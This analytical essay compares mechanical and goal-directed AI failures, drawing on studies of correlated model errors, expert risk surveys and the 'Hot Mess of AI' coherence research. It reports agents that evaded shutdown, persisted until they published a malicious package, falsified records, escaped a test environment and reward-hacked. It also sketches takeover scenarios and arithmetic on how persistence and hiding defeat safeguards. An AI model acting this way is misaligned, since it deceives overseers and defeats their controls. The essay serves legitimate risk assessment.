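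Models from the same developer or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for those factors. One pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, agreed on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) used a different measure and likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. It also found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

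These agreement rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so a checker's value also depends on how often both are wrong. Suppose a model and its checker each get 10% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of questions, and they would agree on a wrong answer to about 0.3%. The 60% agreement rate would raise this to 0.6%. But models also tend to get the same questions wrong. If the checker gets half of the first model's errors wrong too, they will agree on a wrong answer to 3% of questions, and the checker will miss 30% of the first model's errors.

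*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of the models it tested got wrong. On one of them, every model chose the same wrong option. Some of this agreement came from mistakes in the test, so published rates of shared error may be somewhat too high.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement, with models that missed a question choosing the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If the models' errors had been independent, a vote of 15 would have been right more than 99% of the time, even if each model were right only 80% of the time.

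Shared mistakes can do harm without any outage. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had chosen at random. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom a careful human would also have rejected. But if a model rejects a good candidate by mistake, applying elsewhere helps less than it should.

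A shared wrong answer about Colombian law is very different from a shared failure in the software that runs a power grid, which none of these studies tested. But they do show that buying from several suppliers doesn't by itself make AI failures independent.

### Correlated automation failure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how shared failures might become irreversible. In his scenario, people hand over so much of the economy and government to automated systems that they can no longer cope without them. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack exposes some of these systems to conditions unlike those in their training, and they start to fail. Their failures make conditions stranger for other systems, which fail in turn, while frightened people make mistakes too. Christiano called this a "correlated automation failure".

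All of that could result from mechanical failures. It would resemble the 2003 blackout on a much larger scale, with unfamiliar conditions spreading from system to system instead of overloads spreading from one power line to the next. Many people might die before anyone could restore food and power, but the broken machines would do nothing to prevent repairs.

Christiano's own version is partly goal-directed, though. He worried that training could produce systems that seek influence, because such systems would have a reason to perform well while developers were deciding which ones to keep. They would behave as intended as long as that was the best way to gain influence. In a crisis too severe for people to recover from, they might do better by seizing whatever they could.

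The scenario becomes goal-directed when systems act to gain or keep control, and an observer might not notice the change. A city loses power whether a controller shuts down the power station because its readings make no sense or to gain leverage. The difference would appear when engineers switched to manual control, because only the controller seeking leverage would have a reason to take the station back. An assessor who treats the whole scenario as mechanical may underestimate how hard recovery would be. But treating it all as goal-directed would also be a mistake, because depending this heavily on automation is dangerous even if no system is pursuing a goal.

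### The case that goal-directed failures could be worse

Mechanical failures usually end when somebody notices and repairs them, or when nothing is left for them to damage. A system pursuing a goal may remove some of these limits by persisting, changing its methods, hiding its actions or gaining resources.

Persistence greatly improves the odds of getting past an imperfect safeguard. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts to get past it, a faulty script that runs into it once has a 1% chance of getting through. A system that tries 300 different routes, each with an independent 1% chance, gets through about 95% of the time. If staff notice 5% of its failed attempts and shut it down when they do, its chance drops to 17%. But if it hides its attempts so well that they notice only 0.5%, the chance rises to about two-thirds.

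AI systems have already behaved this way on a small scale. Claude Mythos 5 kept changing its methods until it published its malicious package, and the Hugging Face agents replaced their message board and falsified records. As far as investigators could tell, the agents in both cases were only trying to pass an exercise.

One argument for why more capable systems might go further is that very different goals can lead to the same intermediate steps. A system trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess will both usually do better if they keep running, have more computing power and keep their current goal. Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it under the name *instrumental convergence*.

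*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves a mathematical version of this. In a simple example, a system can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among three others. If its goal ranks these four outcomes in random order, being switched off comes first a quarter of the time. The other three-quarters of possible goals would give the system a reason to keep running, and that fraction grows as running leaves more outcomes open.

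Training doesn't pick goals at random, however, and developers can reward a model for accepting shutdown. The theorem also describes perfect pursuit of a goal, which no real system achieves. Sienicki and Sienicki argue only that resources and continued operation could become useful to a system, depending on its goal and constraints. A model with a narrow task and an easy way to abandon it may have little use for either. Anthropic's internal research model always took the permitted way out once it discovered that its practice target was offline.

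There is some direct evidence for the subgoal argument, though it is hard to interpret. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven warning signs, including self-preserving behaviour and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and reports that all seven have appeared in experiments and real deployments. In some cases, models got round shutdown mechanisms to finish a task. The subgoal argument predicts this behaviour, but these cases don't show that any model has tried to keep itself running for years in pursuit of a larger aim.

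Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also compare loss of control with accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, in which complex systems overwhelmed their operators. The comparison supports their point that operators can lose control of a system despite extensive testing. But those accidents were mostly mechanical, so they provide no evidence about how much worse a failure becomes when a system works against its operators.

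### From disaster to extinction

Some people expect goal-directed failure to be much worse than any past disaster. Research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, lists power-seeking and resistance to shutdown among the ways people could lose control of AI systems.

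Sienicki and Sienicki argue that extinction needs a separate explanation, because even an unprecedented global disaster would probably leave survivors. People live in many places and circumstances, and some would adapt. A complete argument needs separate evidence for how the harm would spread, why nobody would stop it, and why the survivors could not recover.

The two kinds of failure differ most at the last step. Broken software has no tendency to oppose recovery, so a mechanical failure would probably need to set off something else, such as a nuclear war, to threaten everyone. A sufficiently capable goal-directed system might prevent recovery because people who regained control could interfere with its goal. If so, there is a strong case that goal-directed failures have a heavier tail. But that case depends on the system being able to outmanoeuvre a determined human response, and beating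 a test scorer once is much weaker evidence of that ability than beating governments many times would be.

Humans might permanently lose their influence without a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people gradually delegating decisions until they have no realistic way to take them back, possibly while remaining alive and prosperous. This could happen with or without goal-directed AI, so an assessor who looks only for sudden disasters could miss it when assessing either kind of failure.

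### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is an influential reply to the case for a heavier tail. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. One reason they give is that organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which leaves time to find problems and write rules.

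Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that badly misaligned systems would fail early. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips turns the world into paperclips. They reply that nobody would give such a system that much power before it had proved reliable on smaller jobs. A robot that took the instruction "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible" too literally might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it.

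This is a good reply to the paperclip story, but it works less well for a system that behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that models can already adjust their behaviour when they detect an evaluation. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of deception an engineering problem, which developers can work on before and after release. They may be right, but engineering problems can go unsolved for years, and a company that thinks it has solved this one may give a model more access than it should.

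The incidents of 2026 support both sides. They happened mostly during tests, and the companies investigated them and began changing their practices, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to learn. But OpenAI's early warning did little good, and PocketOS didn't know how much access its agent had. Slow adoption protects people only if organisations are also slow to give agents access.

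Their other main argument is that harm requires power, and that people can limit an AI system's power without first making its goals safe. They recommend auditing, monitoring and giving systems as little access as possible. They also think society should strengthen its defences against cyberattacks and dangerous diseases, whoever or whatever might cause them. These measures would also limit many mechanical failures. Critics answer that a far more capable system might get around these safeguards, and that competition makes companies reluctant to limit what their products can do.

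In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with the team behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI progress soon becomes explosive. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until what they called strong AGI, roughly a system that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, that alignment is unsolved, and that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure. Much of their remaining disagreement is about how soon such systems will exist and how quickly people will rely on them. An assessor who expects very capable agents with wide access within a few years should therefore assign a higher probability to extreme harm from goal-directed failure than one who expects limited tools under close supervision.

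### What 272 experts believe

The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, rated both kinds of failure on one scale. Its 272 experts from 37 countries answered up to three rounds of questions between September and November 2025. After each round they saw the panel's anonymous ratings and reasons, and could revise their own. They estimated severity only for risks they knew about. For example, 125 claimed expertise in "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", and 127 in "lack of capability or robustness".

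For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new precautions against AI risks, while in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers kept the second description brief, so different experts may have had different precautions in mind.

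Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage that is harder to measure, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The full scale, published by MIT FutureTech, covers ten types of harm, and experts had to use the highest level that applied to any of them. An outage about 19 times as costly as Parametrix's estimate for CrowdStrike would therefore count as catastrophic even if nobody died. The scale's example of catastrophic harm to infrastructure is several countries without power. Read literally, that could include a blackout like the one in Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

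| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | At least 5% | 5–10% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |

The figures for robustness are ranges because the study's text gives only limits. All 24 risks were at 5% or more in both scenarios, and robustness was not among the five that stayed above 10% with mitigations. The two kinds of failure might therefore be almost equally likely to cause a catastrophe once people take sensible precautions. This is consistent with the case for a heavier tail, because the top level includes both a $100 billion outage and human extinction, and the estimates don't show how the risk is divided between them.

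The categories don't match the two kinds of failure exactly, either. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from misuse, misaligned systems and accidents, and the category for risks from interacting agents includes cascading failures. Adding up the mechanical and goal-directed categories would therefore give misleading totals.

When the panellists argued about whether AI has goals, they were in effect also arguing about what to rate. One wrote that no AI tool was yet advanced enough to create its own goals. Another expected that by 2030 models would reliably finish tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, which would make sustained attacks on critical infrastructure possible. A third expected many narrow systems, each maximising something like profit or user engagement, and so predicted more medium-sized harms and fewer extreme ones. The panellist who counted checklist items as AI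 goals imagined an agent deleting a government database of air passengers, a failure someone else might have classified as a lack of robustness.

An average can hide this kind of disagreement. A mean of 17% could come from a panel that agreed on 17%, or from one in which half said 34% and half said zero because they thought AI had no goals. The study found that experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, and that misalignment was among the risks they disagreed about more.

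The researchers describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. Engineers can count how often switches wear out, but 2025–2030 happens only once, so nobody can measure how often a catastrophe would occur in that period. Even a decade without a catastrophe would be only a weak check on the estimates, since a constant risk of 17% every five years leaves a 69% chance of no catastrophe over ten years.

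Forecasters can earn some trust by making many predictions and showing that events they call 17% likely happen about 17% of the time. The Delphi panellists knew about AI risks but had not shown such a record. Earlier research found that subject experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. However, at least one tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, so much of the gap between the tournament estimates and the panel's may come from the definition.

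Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), arguing that forecasters have no comparable past events to count, no accepted theory from which to calculate the risk, and no way to prove their skill at predicting something so rare. This is a good reason for governments not to treat 17% as a measurement. But the lack of a reliable number doesn't make the risk zero, and a government that ignores the estimates is still judging how likely the catastrophe is.

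A more practical approach is to check whether a decision changes over a wide range of estimates. Suppose a programme would remove a tenth of the risk of a $100 billion goal-directed catastrophe over five years. The programme saves $1.7 billion on average if the risk is 17%, and $100 million if it is 1%. A government could justify spending $50 million on it in either case, but a $500 million version would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 5%.

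## As AI improves, do its failures become more random or more consistent?

The argument that goal-directed failures have a heavier tail assumes that a capable system would keep pursuing the same unwanted outcome. If better models instead fail differently each time, goal-directed disasters are less likely and accidents deserve relatively more attention. *The Hot Mess of AI*, which Alexander Hägele and four colleagues published in January 2026, tries to measure which is happening.

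Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the four colleagues, had already proposed in 2023 that more intelligent entities are more of a "hot mess", meaning that they behave less coherently. He tested this by surveying 15 people. Four listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, well-known people and institutions. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by how well their behaviour fitted a single, consistent set of goals. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. However, the rankings were only eleven people's impressions, and the coherence ranking mixed up how many goals an entity has with how effectively it pursues them. A thermostat has one goal and a large company has hundreds, so the thermostat looks more coherent even if the company pursues its goals very effectively.

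### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

The 2026 study replaced these opinions with a measurement. It splits a model's error into two parts. *Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, so it captures mistakes the model makes consistently. *Variance* is how much the individual attempts scatter around that average. If errors are squared, the parts add up:

error = bias² + variance

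*Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

Suppose two models attempt the same ten programming tasks many times, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Both fail 20% of their attempts. Model A always fails the same two tasks, while Model B fails each of the ten tasks one time in five.

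| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Total error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 80% |

Model B's average score on every task is 0.8, which is 0.2 short of a pass, so its squared bias is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The other 0.16 of its error is scatter. Model A has no scatter, because it gets the same result every time it attempts a given task.

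Real models differ in this way too. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested models on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, with three runs of each task. Two models each succeeded in about 59% of runs, but one succeeded in all three runs on 51% of tasks and the other on only 43%.

### What the researchers tested

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the openly available Qwen3 model. They used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 real software problems, and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question, because a single attempt can't show whether an error is consistent.

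The clearest result was that, on every kind of task, models made less consistent errors on questions that took them more reasoning or more actions. Because those questions also tend to be harder, the researchers split each model's attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were much less consistent. By contrast, giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and, for every model except Sonnet 4, made errors slightly more consistent.

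The results for model size were mixed. On easy questions, errors were more consistent in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were less consistent in larger models, but this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern. In Meta's Llama 3 models, errors on the hardest general-knowledge questions did not become less consistent with size.

In a synthetic task, the researchers trained very small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger models got closer to that point, and bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers interpreted this to mean that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

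They also found that averaging *E* of o4-mini's attempts at each science question cut the variance to about 1/*E* of its original size and left the bias unchanged. With Model B's figures, averaging four attempts would reduce the variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and the total error from 0.20 to 0.08, so error-incoherence would fall from 80% to 50%. Agents can rarely benefit from this, because actions such as bank transfers can't be averaged after they are carried out.

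### The industrial accident prediction

The researchers inferred from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI coherently pursuing goals that nobody trained it to pursue. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Models' errors are least consistent on long tasks, and people will give better models longer tasks.

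The researchers also offered a theoretical reason. A language model doesn't naturally move towards one goal, so developers have to train it to, and small deviations build up over a long task unless something corrects them. Critics replied that language models don't naturally write grammatical English either, yet training achieves that easily. The researchers answered that this supported their point, because developers have to work for every useful property and it isn't clear which ones will turn out to be most reliable.

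Bias can come from a gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, or from a gap between what its training rewarded and what people wanted. The researchers believed the second gap was negligible in their tests, where people just wanted correct answers. But they warned that if developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will pursue it more reliably. Its variance and the first gap will shrink, leaving the second gap as nearly all of its remaining error.

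The researchers therefore recommended putting relatively more research into reward hacking and badly specified goals. Reward hacking is partly goal-directed, so anyone who cites the study as a reason to worry only about mechanical failures overlooks part of its advice.

### Does the measure capture incoherence?

In ordinary language, an agent is coherent if its actions fit together, but error-incoherence measures only how much errors vary across separate attempts. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question therefore scores as perfectly coherent, while an agent that carries out a different elaborate harmful plan on each attempt scores as incoherent.

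The researchers accepted part of this criticism. One of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term, and conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially for superintelligent systems. Critics had also complained that the study emphasised experiments in which larger models were less coherent, when many others showed no change or the opposite. The researchers disputed this, but their revised blog post, also called *The Hot Mess of AI*, describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

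*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, October 2026) reanalysed the study's data and found a more technical problem. It also ran the study's code on invented answers to a three-option question. A model that was right eight times out of nine got the maximum error-incoherence of 1, while a model that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125.

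This happens because the formula for multiple-choice questions calculates an "average" answer that gives nearly all the weight to the model's most common answer. If that answer is right, the bias almost disappears and any errors count as variance. As models improve, there are fewer questions they always get wrong, so the ratio can rise even if they change their answers less often. The simpler calculation for programming tasks has the same tendency. If Model B improved until it failed each task only 1% of the time, its error-incoherence would rise from 80% to 99%.

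Graham and colleagues then tried four other measures of inconsistency, including how often two attempts at a question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. This seriously weakens the claim that larger models become less consistent on hard questions. The result about longer reasoning holds up better, because models are less accurate on questions that take them longer, and lower accuracy would tend to reduce the ratio.

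### Rare goals and missing motives

Error-incoherence describes the mix of a model's errors but doesn't measure how many there are or how much harm they do. Critics asked why anyone should be reassured that a powerful model's errors were mostly variance. The researchers replied that this would be a much better situation, because the model's unwanted goals would then differ between copies and over time, unless training had directly rewarded a bad goal.

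That reply gives too little weight to goals that appear only occasionally. Suppose an agent tries to escape its test environment in 1% of runs and does so competently each time. The average error is 0.01, the squared bias is 0.0001, and error-incoherence is 99%. Yet a company that runs the agent a million times will face about 10,000 competent escape attempts. In a less extreme example, Claude Mythos 5 went ahead with the upload of its malicious package in about 45% of replays. By the same arithmetic, about 55% of its error was variance, even though it had pursued the upload persistently in the original run.

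Consistency and goal-directedness are therefore separate questions, and failures can occur in all four combinations.

| | Mechanical | Goal-directed |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | A script with a wrong path empties the same folder every night | An agent rewrites a failing test every time it can't pass honestly |
| **Inconsistent** | An agent skips a step of an emergency procedure in one run but completes it in the next | Mythos 5 goes ahead with its upload in some replays but not others |

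Most of the study's errors are weak evidence about motives. A model that consistently gets a chemistry question wrong may have learned the wrong chemistry. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models economics exam tasks, some of which contained a red herring. The red herring reduced the share of answers with sound reasoning from 58% to 46%, but had little effect on how consistent the answers were. The flaw in the question caused repeatable mistakes, which can be explained without assuming the models had an unwanted goal.

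The researchers answered that a scheming model would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome people didn't want. That is true if the test measures the outcome the model is scheming towards. A model that answers exam questions correctly while it waits for a better opportunity would show neither bias nor variance.

A better argument for the study's relevance starts from the common worry that AI systems will become very good at achieving things before developers have given them the right goals. Such a system's failures should be fairly consistent, because it would be able to achieve whatever goals it had. If failures are inconsistent even as models improve, that is some evidence against the worry. But the evidence is weak, because it comes mostly from exam questions and from models that weren't capable of taking control of anything.

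### Other explanations for the length result

Comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question removes most of the effect of difficulty, but it doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. For some questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support any of them. The question itself would then make longer attempts end in more varied answers, whatever model was answering. The cause could also run the other way, with confusion making a model reason for longer.

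Error-incoherence also groups together failures that need different remedies. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read hours earlier, never look for a fact it could easily have checked, or make a bad choice despite having all the relevant information. An assessor could separate these by repeating the instruction just before the decision and by giving the agent an easy way to ask for more information. In a similar test in Anthropic's replays, a reminder worked much better immediately before an action than three turns earlier. One critic predicted that forgotten instructions would explain most of the inconsistency on long tasks. If so, much of the problem would be poor memory, and research on models' values would do little to fix it.

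### Evidence from 2026 models

The research dates from summer 2025, so the best models it tested are well behind those now in use. It seems no one has fully replicated it on 2026 models, but several newer studies cover parts of the question.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times, using web research and customer service tasks. Even the newest models often succeeded at a task in one run and failed it in another, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem, which makes their results vary more. (Two of the team, Narayanan and Kapoor, also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.)

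Other agent studies also found a lot of inconsistency. In *AeroCopilotBench*, 31% of model-task pairs had both successes and failures over three runs. When a model skipped a step of an emergency procedure, it had often completed that step in another run of the same task. This resembles the industrial accident that Hägele and colleagues predicted, since the model was able to do the step but sometimes didn't. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) cites a similar figure of 22.5% for a different set of tasks, and argues that small random errors in choosing tools build up over a long run, much as small faults combine in Perrow's normal accidents.

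A small experiment also supports the link between task length and inconsistency. *ARIA* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to test the screens and menus in cars, repeating six scenarios five times each. Scenarios of one to three steps always ended the same way, while those of more than seven steps were less stable.

Some evidence points in the other direction. In 8,000 runs of four models, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that the most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also the most consistent. Graham and colleagues asked 16 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, 175 short questions with clear answers or high stakes, 20 times each. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions. They chose questions that a coherent model should easily answer consistently, and none involved long tasks, so the result doesn't contradict the agent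 studies.

The tests also included models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, which safety researchers use as stand-ins for misaligned AI. These models contradicted themselves far more often. One gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was. Experiments on such models may therefore reveal little about how a coherent misaligned system would behave.

Reasoning can make errors more consistent. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared each of two Qwen3 models with its reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, typically by about 13 percentage points. This is compatible with the earlier result about length, because turning reasoning on may narrow a model's wrong answers to a few tempting ones while unusually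 long attempts still vary more than short ones.

Together, these studies don't support a general rule that AI failures become either more random or more consistent as models improve. They do suggest that agents remain inconsistent on long tasks, even though their average performance has improved.

### Models can now complete much longer tasks

METR measures AI progress with a *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, so METR needed longer ones as models improved. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that public models had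 reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

Critics of the hot mess theory see this progress as evidence against it, because an agent can't finish a 27-hour task without staying on course and correcting its mistakes. As a rough calculation, if a model has a constant chance of failing in each hour of a task, a one-hour horizon means a 50% chance per hour, and a 27-hour horizon means about 2.5%. The two sets of tasks differ, so the true improvement may not be twentyfold, but models clearly stay on course for much longer than they did.

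The researchers reply that companies work to reduce the total error, but the total doesn't determine the mix of errors that remain. They are right about the arithmetic. A model with a 27-hour horizon could complete the same half of the 27-hour tasks every time, for an error-incoherence of 0, or complete each task half the time, for an error-incoherence of 50%. METR would report the same horizon in both cases.

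For risk, though, the longer horizon may matter more than the mix of random and consistent failures. An agent that can work for 27 hours has more time to make a careless mistake, and its supervisors have more work to check. It could also pursue an unwanted goal through many more steps than the models of 2025 could. The study gives some reason to expect that many failures on long tasks will be erratic, but an agent that fails erratically in half its runs still does what it set out to do in the other half.

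### What an assessor can use

The study's most practical lesson is to test agents repeatedly. If an agent deletes live data in one run out of 20, a single test will miss the problem 95% of the time, and 30 runs will still miss it about 21% of the time. An assessor needs 59 runs without a deletion to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. The test results can also guide repairs. It makes sense to look for a fixed cause, such as a wrong instruction or a badly specified objective, when a failure recurs in every run, and to limit the damage any single run can do when the failure is intermittent. The assessor can't tell from either pattern whether the agent was pursuing an unwanted goal, and still has to block the route it took and see what it does.

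Error-incoherence can't be converted into shares of a budget. A score of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of the risk is mechanical, because variance includes errors from goals that an agent pursues only occasionally, and bias includes errors from ordinary ignorance. The score also doesn't measure severity. If 80% of a company's failures were inconsistent and cost $1,000 each, while the other 20% were consistent and cost $50,000 each, the consistent failures would account for about 93% of the losses.

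## Does describing AI as an agent distort priorities?

People who control budgets often know an incident only from a written account, so the wording could affect what they fund. Such wording became the subject of a public argument on 29 August 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the Hugging Face attack as the rise and fall of three AI "civilizations", with "brave comrades" and an AI "delighted" by the brotherhood it had built.

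Critics objected for different reasons. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope", and the economist Christian Catalini, who blamed the way companies train models to do well on tests. Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who had helped Patel with his research, answered that it is extremely hard to discuss the incident without describing AI in human terms.

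Hurley (2026) points out in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* that where people worked didn't predict which side they took. At Google DeepMind, Atoosa Kasirzadeh wanted safety researchers to drop words like "self-sacrificing". Her colleague Henry Shevlin warned that people who think of these systems as mere tools will expect them to be more passive and less clever than they are.

### Khlaaf, Newton and Cotra on the attack

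Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she argued that the story of rogue agents hides OpenAI's negligence in training models to attack computer systems, giving them an impossible task and the tools to break out, and failing to watch them. The models' cooperation didn't surprise her, because AI companies train agents to work together and advertise this. She suggested that their comradely language might come from old hacker message boards in the training data. She called talk of intent "a very convenient framing" for OpenAI, because it excuses the company and makes its product look unstoppable.

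Most of this argument would hold even if Khlaaf were wrong about intent. She said a company that really believed its agents had intentions would have taken more care with them. She compared the attack to Chernobyl, where a nuclear reactor ran out of control without being intelligent. She also thought a security researcher who let a self-spreading program escape from a badly built test environment would be in serious trouble, and that OpenAI was facing milder consequences.

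The evidence for negligence is strong. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI admits in its own technical report that it missed or failed to act on several signs of models escaping their test environments. In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio points out that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, and that running a model 1,000 times can mean making the same mistake 1,000 times. Seen this way, much of the "swarm" was a common-cause failure.

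Casey Newton had already answered similar arguments from social media users in *A big week for AI denialism*, published in his technology newsletter, Platformer. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, accepted that attributing values and intent to models can absolve the people who built them. But he argued that a company can be responsible for a model it doesn't fully control. In his view, the attack showed both OpenAI's responsibility, because it had left its models unattended for days, and its lack of full control, because the models had gone to great lengths to achieve the objectives it trained them to pursue.

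Newton considered some of the other objections irrelevant. He argued that if models learn to hack from science fiction and hackers' stories, that makes the problem worse, and that a company under attack has little reason to care whether the attacker is sentient. He called it ridiculous to suggest that OpenAI had staged the attack as marketing, because its models had broken into a partner company and law enforcement was involved.

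Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the attack with Wijk and Greenblatt, drew the most alarming conclusion, writing that, compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The earlier cases typically involved one agent editing a test or opening an answer file, whereas this attack involved over 1,000 agents that worked on projects outlasting any single agent's run and hid evidence of what they had done.

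Cotra argued that another jump of that size could motivate agents to keep a secret operation running inside an AI company, and she expected them to be capable of it within about six months. The hidden agents could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models, and they would gain influence as the company handed over more of its work. She wasn't sure there would be another warning this clear. The Hugging Face agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people, but later agents might try harder.

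Khlaaf replied that the investigators had speculated too much from limited evidence, since they had the agents' messages and written reasoning but not the system logs. She also objected to companies choosing their own auditors. Both are good reasons to be cautious about inferring the agents' goals, but they matter less for Cotra's comparison with earlier reward hacks, which depends mostly on what the agents did. Cotra's 50% is the weaker part of her argument, because it expresses a feeling about how far away a takeover is, and nobody knows how to measure that distance or whether the next step is harder than the last.

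### Explanation, responsibility and spending

People in this dispute conflate three questions: whether a goal explains the behaviour, who is responsible for the harm, and what should be funded. People distinguish these questions easily enough when the agent is an animal.

Suppose a dog gets out through an open gate and bites a postal worker. Most people would say the dog was trying to get out and would have tried the hedge if the gate had been shut, but they wouldn't think this excuses the owner. If a burglar had forced the gate, the dog would have had the same goal, but much of the blame would move to the burglar. If a loose roof tile had hit the postal worker instead, the owner could be just as responsible, even though tiles have no goals.

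An owner whose dog is trying to get out should check the hedge before relying on a latch, but the dog's goal doesn't settle what the owner should buy. A $20 latch may still be the best purchase if the hedge is thick enough, and fixing the roof may be more urgent than containing the dog.

Khlaaf, Newton and Cotra agree about more than their language suggests. Khlaaf told PBS that the models were "just pursuing an objective they have been trained to do". That is a goal-directed explanation by the definition used here, and it is compatible with her denial that models have intent. Newton gives nearly the same explanation. If Cotra is right, OpenAI's missing controls were even more serious than Khlaaf thinks. The computer scientist Justin Cappos combines similar views in NYU's *What Went Wrong*. He said that models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless trained otherwise, and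 that competition gives companies little incentive to restrain them. The remaining disagreement, like the one over *AI as Normal Technology*, is largely about how soon agents will become too capable for ordinary security engineering to contain.

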